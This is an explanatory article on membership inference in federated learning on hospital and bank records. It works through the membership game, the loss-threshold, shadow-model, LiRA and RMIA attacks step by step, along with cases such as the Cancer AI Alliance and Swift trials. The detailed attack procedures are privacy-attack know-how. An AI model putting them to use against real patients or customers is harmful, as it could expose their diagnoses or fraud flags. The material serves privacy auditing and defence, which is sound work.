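# Membership inference in federated learning on medical and financial records

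## Federated learning and the membership question

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across several institutions without collecting their records in one place. Each institution trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to the model to a central server, which combines them and sends back an improved model. Hospitals use it to build models for diagnosis and prognosis, and banks have begun to try it for detecting payment fraud.

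Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular record was used to train a model, either from the finished model or from the updates exchanged during training. In federated learning, the records stay with the institution that holds them, but the model trained on them is shared. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024) give the usual example in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*. An attacker who learns that someone's medical record helped to train a cancer model may infer that the person has cancer.

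### Why the records stay at home

The alternative to federated learning is to copy all the data into one database and train there. The law often prevents hospitals from doing this. Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026), in *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, cite the General Data Protection Regulation in Europe and HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues (2026), in *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP*, add that contracts can forbid pooling where the law does not. Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024), in *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech*, observe that banks also face privacy rules and regulators, and that they guard their data as intellectual property.

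Pooling data is still possible. Five banks in Singapore have begun to pool transaction data so that AI can detect scam patterns that a single bank could miss, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). In the United States, FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, has clarified what banks may share to stop scams. *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (Pape, 2026) reports that the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, welcomed the clarification but wants Congress to write the protection for such sharing into law. A bank considering a fraud federation should therefore find out what it may share directly before assuming that federation is its only option.

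*Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models*, a systematic review covering 160 health-care studies and 8,149 head-to-head comparisons, provides the broadest evidence on what an institution gains by joining a federation. It groups federated models with other decentralised ones. As Garcia-Dias and colleagues summarise it, the decentralised models beat models trained by a single institution in 83% of comparisons on accuracy. Where training alone had fallen short of clinical usefulness, the median gain was between 7.6 and 27 percentage points.

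Pooling still performs slightly better than federating. It did better in 78% of comparisons on measures that depend on a cut-off, such as accuracy, but in only 51% on the ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones. Where both approaches were good enough for clinical use, the median gap was 0.7 to 1.5 points. So a hospital that cannot lawfully pool its data loses little performance by federating and may gain a lot over working alone, at least on the tasks researchers have chosen to publish.

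### One round of training

A model is, for present purposes, a long list of numbers, its parameters, which turn an input such as a scan or a payment into a prediction. Write θ for the whole list. The *loss* is a number that measures how far a prediction falls from the right answer. Training lowers the average loss over the training records:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(F(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of n records, yᵢ is its correct label, F(xᵢ; θ) is the model's prediction and ℓ is the loss on that record. The *gradient* of the loss, ∇L(θ), measures how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. To reduce the loss, the training program moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction, from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the step. It then repeats the process, usually on a small random batch of records each time.

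In a federation, the institutions that train are the *participants* and the server that combines their work is the *coordinator*. The commonest recipe for combining is federated averaging, or FedAvg; Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, call it the most widely employed aggregation algorithm. One *round* goes like this:

1. The coordinator sends the current parameters θ to every participant.
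2. Participant k starts from θ, trains on its own nₖ records, typically for many gradient steps, and arrives at its own parameters θₖ.
3. The participant sends back θₖ or, what comes to the same thing, its *update* Δₖ = θₖ − θ.
4. The coordinator takes an average in which each participant counts in proportion to its number of records:

θ′ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) θₖ = θ + Σₖ (nₖ/n) Δₖ

where n is now the total number of records across all participants. The next round starts from θ′, and the rounds go on until the loss on a separate set of records stops falling.

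Babendererde and colleagues used federated learning to train a model to outline tissue in microscope slides of colorectal cancer. The participants were the university hospitals of Cologne, Essen and Leipzig, which had 3, 3 and 6 training cases, and the coordinator was in Darmstadt. The small example below uses these case counts with invented parameter values. It follows a single parameter that is 0.40 when the round begins.

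| Hospital | Cases | Weight | Value sent back | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne | 3 | 0.25 | 0.60 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Essen | 3 | 0.25 | 0.52 | +0.12 | +0.03 |
| Leipzig | 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

The weighted updates add up to +0.03, so the new value is 0.43. An unweighted average would have given about 0.47, because the two smaller hospitals together would have counted for more than the larger one.

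A better reason for the weights than fairness is that they make the weighted average of the three hospitals' losses equal the average loss over all twelve cases. The same holds for the gradients. If every hospital took exactly one step over all its cases, federated averaging would therefore give the same model as one step on the pooled cases. With many local steps this is no longer true, because each hospital's copy of the model shifts towards fitting that hospital's own records. Researchers call this *client drift*, and Babendererde and colleagues suspect it in their own results. Leipzig trained on slides from Munich while the other two hospitals trained on slides from Cologne. On a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, Leipzig scored 0.691, against 0.822 in Cologne and 0.748 in Essen. The federated model still averaged 0.754, compared with 0.719 for a model trained on the pooled cases,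 but twelve cases are far too few to conclude that federation beats pooling.

The arithmetic also affects privacy. If each hospital takes that single step, Cologne's update is the average of three gradients, one per case, so each case accounts for a third of it. After the coordinator averages the hospitals' updates, each of those cases accounts for a twelfth of the result. An update combines contributions from individual records, and the fewer records it combines, the less it obscures each one. It is therefore surprising that Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues write that updates "do not reflect private or personal information about the users", in a survey that later lists membership inference among the threats.

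The membership question also involves *overfitting*, which occurs when a model fits peculiarities of its training records that do not carry over to new ones. The model's loss is then lower on the training records than on new ones. Suppose a diagnostic model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 98% for a patient in the training set and 70% for a comparable patient outside it. The usual loss for such models is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the two losses are about 0.02 and 0.36. Because of this gap, the model will do worse on the ward than it did in development, and an attacker can infer which patient was in the training set.

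### Which kind of federation

A *cross-silo* federation joins a small number of organisations that each hold a lot of data, while a *cross-device* federation joins a very large number of phones or similar devices that each hold a little. Much of the early engineering was for phones, and some of its assumptions do not hold for organisations. On a phone, the participant is more or less one person, so hiding the participant hides the person. A hospital's update mixes data from many patients, so concealing which hospital sent it can still leave a patient exposed, and protecting the patients can still leave the hospital identifiable. The two types also differ in who can coordinate them. Bai and colleagues note that one of the participants in a cross-silo federation can take the role. Among banks, this could mean that the others send their updates to a competitor's server.

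The data can also be divided in two ways. In *horizontal* federated learning, the participants hold the same features about different people. *Using machine learning methods to investigate the impact of comorbidities* describes a typical case, in which hospitals in Taipei, Hsinchu and Yunlin trained a model of COVID-19 mortality on identical fields for their separate patients. In *vertical* federated learning, the participants hold different features about the same people, as when an online retailer and a bank combine shopping and credit records to train a loan model. Usually only one participant has the labels, and the participants have to match their records person by person before training.

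The retailer and the bank will normally know who is in the joint training set because they matched their records to build it, so membership is mainly secret from outsiders. In a horizontal federation, each participant knows only the people in its own training data, so other participants as well as outsiders might want to find out who else is included. The hospital and bank federations described below are cross-silo and horizontal.

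### The membership game

Whether a model "leaks membership" sounds vague, and researchers make it exact by turning it into a game between a referee and an attacker.

1. The referee draws a training set from some population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The referee tosses a fair coin. On heads, the referee picks a record at random from the training set, a *member*. On tails, the referee draws a fresh record from the same population, a *non-member*.
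3. The referee hands the attacker the record, together with whatever access the attacker is supposed to have. That may be the model's outputs, its parameters or, in a federation, the updates from each round.
4. The attacker must say which way the coin fell.

An attacker who guesses at random wins half the time. In general, the chance of winning is ½ + ½(TPR − FPR), where the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker flags as members and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker flags as members. An attacker who flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members wins 60% of games. An attacker who flags everybody wins half the time, because both rates are 100%.

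Overfitting makes the crudest attack work. The attacker computes the model's loss on a record and answers "member" if the loss is low. Any threshold between 0.02 and 0.36 would separate the two patients in the example. In real data, the losses of members and non-members overlap much more, and better tests have to account for records that are easy to predict whether or not they were in training.

Members and non-members must come from the same population. If the members were all slides from Cologne and the non-members all slides from Munich, an attacker could succeed by recognising the scanner or the stain, without learning anything about what training did to the model. This mistake is easy to make in federated learning because participants' records do differ. Inferring that a slide came from a hospital in the federation does not show that this patient's slide was in the training set.

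The attacker in the game already has the record, which distinguishes membership inference from two other attacks that people often confuse with it. In *attribute inference*, the attacker has part of a record and wants a missing field. For example, an attacker who knows a patient's age, sex and medication might use the model to guess the diagnosis. This can succeed against people who were never in the training set, because a model that has learned a real link between a drug and a disease will support the same guess about anyone who takes the drug. In *reconstruction*, the attacker starts without the record and tries to recover it, for example by searching for an input that would have produced the update a hospital sent. Bai and colleagues list reconstruction as a separate risk of exchanging updates. They also list inferring properties of another participant's dataset as a whole, which need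 not expose anyone in it.

The attacks are distinct, but one can lead to another. An attacker who knows all but one field of a record can try each possible value, run a membership test on each version and keep the one that looks most like a member. Conversely, an attacker who accurately reconstructs a record from an update has shown that it was in the training set. Membership is thus the least an attacker can learn about a particular training record, and a federation that resists membership inference well has done much of what is needed to resist reconstruction. It may still have no protection against attribute inference, which relies on patterns the model is meant to learn.

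### A cancer alliance and a payments trial

The Cancer AI Alliance runs federated learning on real patient data from four American cancer centres (Dana-Farber, Fred Hutch, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins). Dana-Farber puts their combined data at more than a million patients. Fred Hutch (2026) reports that by March 2026 the alliance was testing its platform on eight pilot projects. One project concerns cancer that has spread to the bones. Early radiation may prevent fractures and spinal cord compression, but there are too many patients to treat them all, so Clemens Grassberger, who leads the project, wants a model that identifies those at highest risk. His group designs the model's structure using Fred Hutch's own data, then sends it to the other centres. Each centre trains the model on roughly 70% of its records and sends back the weights. The remaining 30% are used to test the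 updated model.

Fred Hutch describes the approach as collaboration "without compromising patient privacy", and the centres do de-identify the records first. De-identification helps, but it does not rule out membership inference. An attacker who has a patient's clinical details, perhaps from an insurer's file, can try to infer whether a record with those details was in the training data, even if the data contains no names. Neither centre's account reports a test of this. The alliance could readily run one, since the 70/30 split already gives it members and non-members from the same hospitals.

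Other recent hospital federations posed less risk to patient privacy. Babendererde and colleagues used public datasets, and Garcia-Dias and colleagues used synthetic chest X-rays in a federation linking sites in Britain and Thailand. Both groups were mainly testing whether federated learning would run across real hospital networks.

The best-known trial in finance, which was also a rehearsal, involved Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,500 institutions, and 13 international banks, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo. In the design that Dave and Santhanagopalan describe, Swift sends each bank a copy of its model for detecting unusual payments, the banks train their copies on their own transactions, and Swift's server combines the resulting updates. The server runs inside hardware that isolates the computation, and the design includes secure aggregation,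 a cryptographic method that lets Swift see only the sum of the banks' updates.

Swift (2025) reports that the federated model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. The trial used ten million artificial transactions, so it put no real customer at risk. The use of artificial data also means that the trial offers little evidence about how much information a model trained on real payments would leak, and the doubled effectiveness may not hold for real fraud. Swift said it planned to add participants and then start a second phase with real transaction data. As of early December 2026, it had not publicly announced that this phase had begun.

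## Deciding what membership would reveal

Confirming that a person's record was in a training set discloses whatever the people in that set have in common. A hospital or bank can work out what that is before it trains a model, using only its rules for choosing the records. If every record comes from a patient with HIV, anyone who learns that a person's record was included learns that this person has HIV. If the records come from everybody who visited a large general hospital over ten years, membership reveals little beyond a visit.

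Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer.

*Prediction of checkpoint inhibitor immunotherapy efficacy* (2025) reports that SCORPIO, one such model, was trained on data from 1,628 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering, across 17 types of cancer. Confirming that someone was in that group would reveal that they had cancer, received an immunotherapy drug and were a patient at that centre.

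### From membership to diagnosis

In most training groups, only some people share the sensitive fact, so learning that someone is a member changes the probability that they share it. *An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning* (Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez, 2025) introduces its attack with a cancer example. About 286,664 new cancer cases were expected in Spain in 2024, so a person picked at random had about a 0.6% chance, or 1 in 166, of a diagnosis that year.

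Suppose a hospital trains a model to tell cancer patients from healthy people, and the model's published description shows that half the training records belong to cancer patients. Developers often balance their data like this so that the model has enough cases to learn from. A person confirmed to be in the training data then has a 50% probability of having cancer, more than eighty times the starting probability.

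An attacker is seldom certain of membership. Let q be the attacker's confidence that the person is a member, s the share of the training group with cancer, and b the probability of cancer for a non-member. Then

P(cancer) = q·s + (1 − q)·b

With q at 80%, this gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.006, or about 40%. The table keeps b at 0.6% and varies the other two.

| Share of training group with cancer | Attacker certain | Attacker 80% sure | Attacker 30% sure |
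|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 15% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 30% |

The right starting point is what the attacker already believes about this person, though the national average is more convenient. A neighbour who has seen a man of seventy walk into an oncology ward every week learns little from his membership in a cancer dataset. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) counts an attack as a real threat only if it significantly shifts what the attacker believed beforehand.

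The attacker's confidence, q, depends partly on how many of the people tested are members. If that proportion is p, the chance that a flagged person really is a member is

q = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Jebreel and colleagues apply this formula to an early attack on an image classifier that classified only 20% of new pictures correctly. The attack flagged 99% of members and about 3% of non-members. If half the candidates are members, a flag is correct 97% of the time. If a tenth are members, it is correct 78% of the time, close to the 80% in the cancer example. If one in a hundred is a member, it is correct only about 25% of the time, and the probability of cancer falls to about 13%. An attacker who tests a whole city is therefore much less dangerous than one who already knows that the target attended the hospital.

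### Pooled DNA and the 2008 restrictions

Geneticists faced this problem before machine learning researchers did. Genome-wide association studies compare the DNA of people with and without a disease. Researchers used to publish how common each variant was in each group, at hundreds of thousands of positions where people's DNA commonly differs. They assumed these averages concealed the individuals.

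Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that they did not. At each position j, a person's own variant frequency Yⱼ is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the person carries no copies, one or two. The test compares it with the frequency in a reference population, Popⱼ, and in the pooled group, Mⱼ:

Dⱼ = |Yⱼ − Popⱼ| − |Yⱼ − Mⱼ|

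Suppose a variant has a frequency of 0.300 in the population, and someone with two copies joins 99 people who match that average. The pooled frequency becomes 0.307 and D is 0.007. Chance differences between groups of a hundred people are several times larger, so one position can't show whether someone is a member. But the small shifts towards a member's DNA add up when D is averaged over 500,000 positions, while for a non-member of similar ancestry they should cancel out.

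Homer and colleagues tested this on DNA mixtures of known composition. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified every contributor, including people who supplied less than 1% of the DNA, with no false positives. In two-person mixtures, the test also flagged contributors' relatives, so a parent's DNA could reveal that their child had contributed.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) removed pooled results from its public databases on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper appeared. Researchers could still apply for access. NIH (2008) reported that the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium and the Broad Institute had also withdrawn such data. NIH explained in its fact sheet that a match would link a person to the dataset's characteristics, such as having the disease under study. NIH knew of no misuse, and an attacker would first have needed a detailed genetic profile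 of the target. David Craig, who led the research team, said the risk sounded "kind of farfetched", according to The Scientist's *NIH reins in genome access*.

About ten years later, NIH reopened access to the summary results of most studies it funds. *Access to Genomic Summary Results* reported no known case of such data exposing anyone, apart from researchers' demonstrations. NIH kept extra protection for studies of isolated populations and of rare or stigmatising traits.

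That decade is useful evidence that a proven attack need not lead to widespread harm, but weaker evidence that no harm occurred, because victims might never find out. Moritz Knolle of the Technical University of Munich describes a hypothetical case in TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026). A cancer patient donates data to research, recovers, and years later applies for private supplementary insurance. By then, an attacker has discovered that the patient's data helped to train a tumour model, and the information has reached the insurer through a data broker's risk profile. The insurer charges the patient more because of it, and the patient never learns why.

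In *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), NIH classed generative models trained on its controlled genomic data as derivatives of that data. Until it issued further guidance, researchers could share such a model only with collaborators whom NIH had also approved. A federation training one would have to check that NIH had approved every participant.

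### Defaulted loans, fraud flags and trading orders

Banks can apply the same rule, although they have much less evidence about actual harm. A model that predicts how much a lender will recover from a defaulted loan is trained only on defaults, so a confirmed member is a borrower who defaulted. If that borrower is a firm, a supplier could refuse it credit, and a competitor could use the default to frighten its customers. A model used to decide whether to grant loans is normally trained on both good and bad loans, so membership reveals mainly that the person or firm borrowed.

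There are arguments that this harm could occur, but no documented cases. Jebreel and colleagues list a membership attack on a public credit dataset, where 90% of the records the attack flagged had been used to train the model. The model was badly overfitted, with 92% accuracy on its training records and 75% on new ones. The result shows that credit records can leak from an overfitted model, but not that anyone has used such a leak against a borrower.

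The law already recognises the harm of disclosing that a bank has flagged an account as suspicious. US banks report suspected crimes to the authorities in suspicious activity reports. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on SAR Confidentiality* (2026) restates the rule that a bank may not disclose such a report to its subject, or disclose any information that would reveal the report exists. Disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file. Li, Ranbaduge and Ng (2024) observe in *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* that the fear of tipping off a suspect also holds back cooperation between banks.

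Suppose several banks train a model to sort suspicious accounts by type of money laundering, using only accounts that they have reported. Confirming that an account was in the training data would then reveal that it had been reported. This could also harm an innocent customer, since Li and colleagues stress that transaction data alone cannot establish a crime. A model trained on all payments poses a different problem, because membership would show only that a payment took place, and the confidentiality rule does not cover the underlying transactions. The danger of tipping someone off is well documented, but the claim that a membership attack could do it is still theoretical.

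Membership in a trading firm's training data could expose a client, a position or a strategy, depending on how the firm selects the orders it trains on. For example, several brokers might jointly train a model to predict the cost of executing large orders. The counterparty to a trade knows the security, price, size and time. If it could confirm that the order was in one broker's training data, it would learn which broker handled the order and could perhaps guess the client. If the training set contained only pieces of very large orders, membership would suggest that someone was still building or selling a large position. If all the orders came from one strategy, several confirmed members would begin to show when that strategy buys and sells.

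The closest published support for these trading harms is a general warning in *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), IBM's catalogue of AI risks, that membership inference could give competitors insight into how a company trained its model. The trading harms rest on argument alone, and they probably fade faster than medical ones. Knowing about a position that a fund closed two years ago is of little use to a rival, whereas a cancer diagnosis can affect an insurance application decades later. A broker can therefore reduce the harm by training only on old orders, if the model still works well enough with stale data.

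### An attacker who already has the record

A common objection is that an attacker needs the target's record to infer membership, and so must already know the secret. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) makes the related point that detecting membership does not by itself show a privacy risk, and that the attack becomes far more worrying if it works with less information about the person. The objection holds when the record contains the sensitive fact. Someone who has stolen a file stating that a patient has leukaemia gains little by confirming that a hospital trained a leukaemia model on it.

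Membership can reveal sensitive information that is missing from the record itself. A blood count does not normally show that a patient has cancer, but its presence in the training set of an immunotherapy model does. An employer or insurer might hold the blood count for ordinary reasons. SCORPIO, one such model, also uses clinical characteristics, so someone with only the blood results would have an incomplete record and would find it harder to infer membership.

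An attacker can sometimes infer membership from an incomplete record. In their patient-level audit of medical AI, Knolle and colleagues found that some emergency patients remained highly exposed to an attacker who had only basic details such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. In *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed 40% of the features from their target records and scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is a weak result, especially because their attacker had full access to the model's parameters.

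Training on a patient's record can also affect a model's predictions on that patient's later records. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, trained 200 models on different halves of a patient population and compared predictions from models trained with and without each person's past records. For random forests, a common type of model, inclusion significantly changed the predictions on 94% of the training records but on only 2% of the same patients' later emergency records. For a neural network, the figures were 3.6% and 0.1%. An attacker who had only a later record, such as next year's blood test, would therefore usually, but not always, fail to tell whether the patient's earlier records were in the training data.

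The objection is weaker when the participants are banks. Both banks in a transfer record its amount, time, direction and currency (*Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering*, 2026). A participant may therefore already have a record of the payment it wants to test, and lack only the other bank's assessment of the customer.

### Broad cohorts reveal little

An attacker learns almost nothing from someone's membership of a broad, unselected group. In the first row of the table, cancer is as common in the training group as outside it, so the probability that a person has cancer stays at 0.6% even if their membership is certain. In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle likewise contrasted learning that someone is a UK citizen with learning that they had a particular cancer treatment.

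Jebreel and colleagues take the objection further, arguing that if the training data cover an entire population, everyone already knows who the members are. If the data cover only part of the population, someone outside the training set may share the details the attacker knows, so the target can plausibly deny being the person in the data. They conclude that membership inference cannot establish a sensitive attribute beyond doubt in this case.

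This standard requires more certainty than many attackers need. An insurer could act on a 40% probability of cancer, and Jebreel and colleagues concede that uncertain inferences may provide leads. Deniability also depends on how distinctive the known details are. Twenty blood values measured to a decimal place, for example, match far fewer people than an age and a postcode do.

The objection is still largely right, and institutions can easily reduce harm by widening the group before they add any technical protection. Adding patients without the disease until they make up 90% of the records cuts the chance that a confirmed member has the disease from 100% to 10%. This is impossible for some models, such as those that predict response to immunotherapy, because healthy people have no response to predict. Those models need stronger protection, much as NIH kept extra safeguards for studies of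 stigmatising traits.

The way a bank balances its training data also affects what membership reveals. Suppose one account in a thousand carries a fraud flag, and the bank discards ordinary accounts until half the training set is flagged. Learning that an account is in the training set then raises the probability that it is flagged from 0.1% to 50%. If the bank instead keeps all the ordinary accounts and gives the flagged ones more weight in the loss, the probability stays at 0.1%. The heavier weights may make flagged records easier to identify as members, so the bank would still have to test the model against membership inference.

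In a federation, what membership reveals depends on what the attacker can see. Suppose three general hospitals each hold 30,000 records, 5% from cancer patients, and a cancer centre holds 10,000, all from cancer patients. An attacker who confirms membership from the finished model learns that the person belongs to a group in which 14.5% have cancer, while one who can trace the record to the cancer centre's update learns that the person has cancer.

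## How a membership test works on a finished model

An *outsider*, someone with access only to the finished model or its outputs, can submit a patient's record and read the probability that the model assigns to each diagnosis. A membership test turns those probabilities into a score and flags the record as a member if the score passes a threshold. Choosing what to compare the score with is hard because a model can assign just as high a probability to a diagnosis in an easy case that was never in its training data. Participants and the coordinator can run the same tests and can also use signals that exist only during training.

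### One threshold for every record

A crude test flags any record on which the model's loss is below a threshold. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, set the threshold at the model's average loss on its training records, so the attacker needs only the target's record and that average.

They also proved that a gap between the losses on training records and new ones always gives an attacker something to work with. They measured success by the *advantage*, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Suppose that no loss can exceed B, and that the attacker answers "non-member" with probability ℓ/B, where ℓ is the record's loss. Then

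advantage = (average loss on new records − average loss on training records) / B

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this attacker answers "member" whenever the model is right. The attacker's advantage then equals the model's accuracy on its training records minus its accuracy on new ones.

For a model that predicts a quantity, such as days in hospital, anyone running the test can calculate the threshold from the error figures that developers often publish. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one day for training patients and two days for everyone else. An error smaller than 1.36 days is more likely to come from a training patient. Flagging every record with an error that small identifies about 83% of members but also wrongly flags 50% of non-members, because the model predicts many new patients well.

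### Shadow models

An attacker can learn more about how members and non-members differ by training imitations of the target model. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, called these imitations *shadow models*. Other researchers also call them *reference models*. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker collects records that resemble the target model's training data.
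2. The attacker trains several shadow models on parts of this collection, and keeps some records out of each one.
3. The attacker submits both kinds of record to each shadow model and labels its outputs "in" or "out".
4. From these labelled outputs, the attacker trains a classifier to tell members from non-members, with a separate version for each answer the target model can give.
5. The attacker submits the target's record to the real model and runs the classifier on the output.

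The attack classifier can use the whole list of probabilities and apply a different standard to each diagnosis. Shokri and colleagues reached over 70% accuracy against a model of Texas hospital stays, where random guessing would have scored 50%. That model was right on 66% of its training records and 51% of new ones, so an attacker who only checked whether its answer was right would have scored 57.5%.

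Attacks that use shadow models still have a weakness because the classifier applies the same standard to all patients with the same diagnosis, even though some can be much easier to diagnose than others.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Average accuracy combines the true-positive and false-positive rates into one number and hides whether the test can identify anyone with confidence.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of people perfectly and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first does real harm.

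Real tests show the same problem. The loss threshold is good at identifying non-members but almost useless for identifying members. Carlini and colleagues tested it on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it was right about 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of photographs with the lowest losses, where the attacker should be surest of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest losses, which it classed as non-members, it was always right.

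Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that setting, the true-positive rate is the share of members an attacker can find while wrongly flagging only one non-member in a thousand.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that early tests used one threshold for all records, and that calibrating the threshold to each record greatly improves the tests. Carlini and colleagues introduced the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which does this by estimating how the model would respond to each record with and without training on it.

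1. The attacker draws many training sets from similar data, puts the target's record in half of them, and trains a reference model on each.
2. The attacker submits the record to every reference model and notes p, the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
3. The attacker converts each p to a score, φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas these scores roughly follow a bell curve.
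4. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the scores from models trained without it.
5. The attacker obtains the target model's score, s, and compares the heights of the two curves at that point:

Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ²_out)

Here N(s; μ, σ²) is the height at s of a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ². A ratio above 1 favours membership. If the curves are accurate, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other test based on this score finds more members at the same false-positive rate.

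Suppose that the target model gives each of two patients' diagnoses a probability of 97%, which is a score of 3.5, and that all the curves have a standard deviation of 1.

| Patient | Average score with the record | Average score without it | Observed score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | about 20 |
| Typical | 4 | 3.8 | 3.5 | about 0.9 |

Because both standard deviations are 1, the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two averages multiplied by the distance of s from their midpoint. For the unusual patient this is 3 × (3.5 − 2.5) = 3, which gives a ratio of e³, or about 20. For the typical patient it is 0.2 × (3.5 − 3.9) = −0.08, which gives a ratio of about 0.9. The attacker therefore has strong evidence that the unusual patient was in the training data, but almost no evidence either way about the typical one. A loss threshold could not separate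 the two patients, because both have a loss of 0.03.

The same figures show that some patients can be much more exposed than others. Suppose the attacker sets each patient's threshold so that the test would wrongly flag that patient in one out of a thousand training runs. If both patients are members, the test will flag the unusual patient in about 46% of runs and the typical patient in about 0.2%.

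Carlini and colleagues compared the three tests on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The true-positive rates below were measured at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Test | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | True-positive rate, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | True-positive rate, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
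| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

On CIFAR-10, giving each record its own threshold raised the true-positive rate from 0.0% to 1.7%. Converting the probabilities to scores and fitting bell curves raised it to 5.6%. Submitting shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph brought it to 8.4%, but that step has no obvious equivalent for a row of blood test results.

This version of LiRA, called *online*, requires reference models trained on the target's record, so the attacker may have to train new ones for each new target. The *offline* version uses only models trained without the record, and measures how often a non-member would score as high as the target does. A non-member would match the unusual patient's score only 0.6% of the time, which suggests that the patient's record was in the training data, but would match the typical patient's score 62% of the time. Carlini and colleagues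 found the offline version only slightly weaker, but later researchers who ran their code got much worse results with the offline version.

### RMIA

LiRA needs many reference models to estimate each record's curves. It can also mistake a generally confident model for one that has memorised a particular record. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, addressed both problems with RMIA, the robust membership inference attack, which compares the target's record x with many other records z from the same population. For each pair, the attacker calculates

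R(x, z) = [P(x | θ) / P(x)] / [P(z | θ) / P(z)]

P(x | θ) is the probability the target model gives to the correct answer for x, and P(x) is the average probability the reference models give to that answer. The membership score is the share of records z for which R is at least γ, which the attacker sets at 1 or slightly higher.

Suppose the reference models give the unusual patient's diagnosis an average probability of 86% and the target model gives it 97%, a ratio of 1.13. If that ratio is lower for 95% of the comparison patients, the unusual patient scores 0.95 when γ is 1. The score would be lower if the target model were 1.13 times as confident as the reference models about every patient.

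RMIA works with far fewer reference models than LiRA. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that, with four reference models on CIFAR-10, RMIA identified 2.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, compared with 1.4% for online LiRA. With 254, the figures were 4.3% and 3.4%. Researchers disagree about which test is better when computing power is plentiful. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) cites a later comparison in which LiRA identified substantially more vulnerable records than RMIA.

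### When few candidates are members

A flag is weaker evidence of membership when few of the candidates are members, and a low false-positive rate then matters most. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 are in the training data, with a true-positive rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The test flags 30 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so only 30 of the 129 people flagged, or about 23%, are members.

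If the test found twice as many members, the share of flagged records that belong to members would rise to only 38%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 75%, because the test would then flag only about 10 non-members.

The likelihood ratio shows the same effect for one person. The attacker multiplies the prior odds of membership by the ratio. If the unusual patient started with even odds, a ratio of 20 raises the probability of membership to 95%. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, the same ratio raises it to 17%.

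Most published experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) objected in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* that real attackers usually face more non-members than members. In their example, the members are the patients a hospital admitted during an epidemic, and the non-members are the rest of the city.

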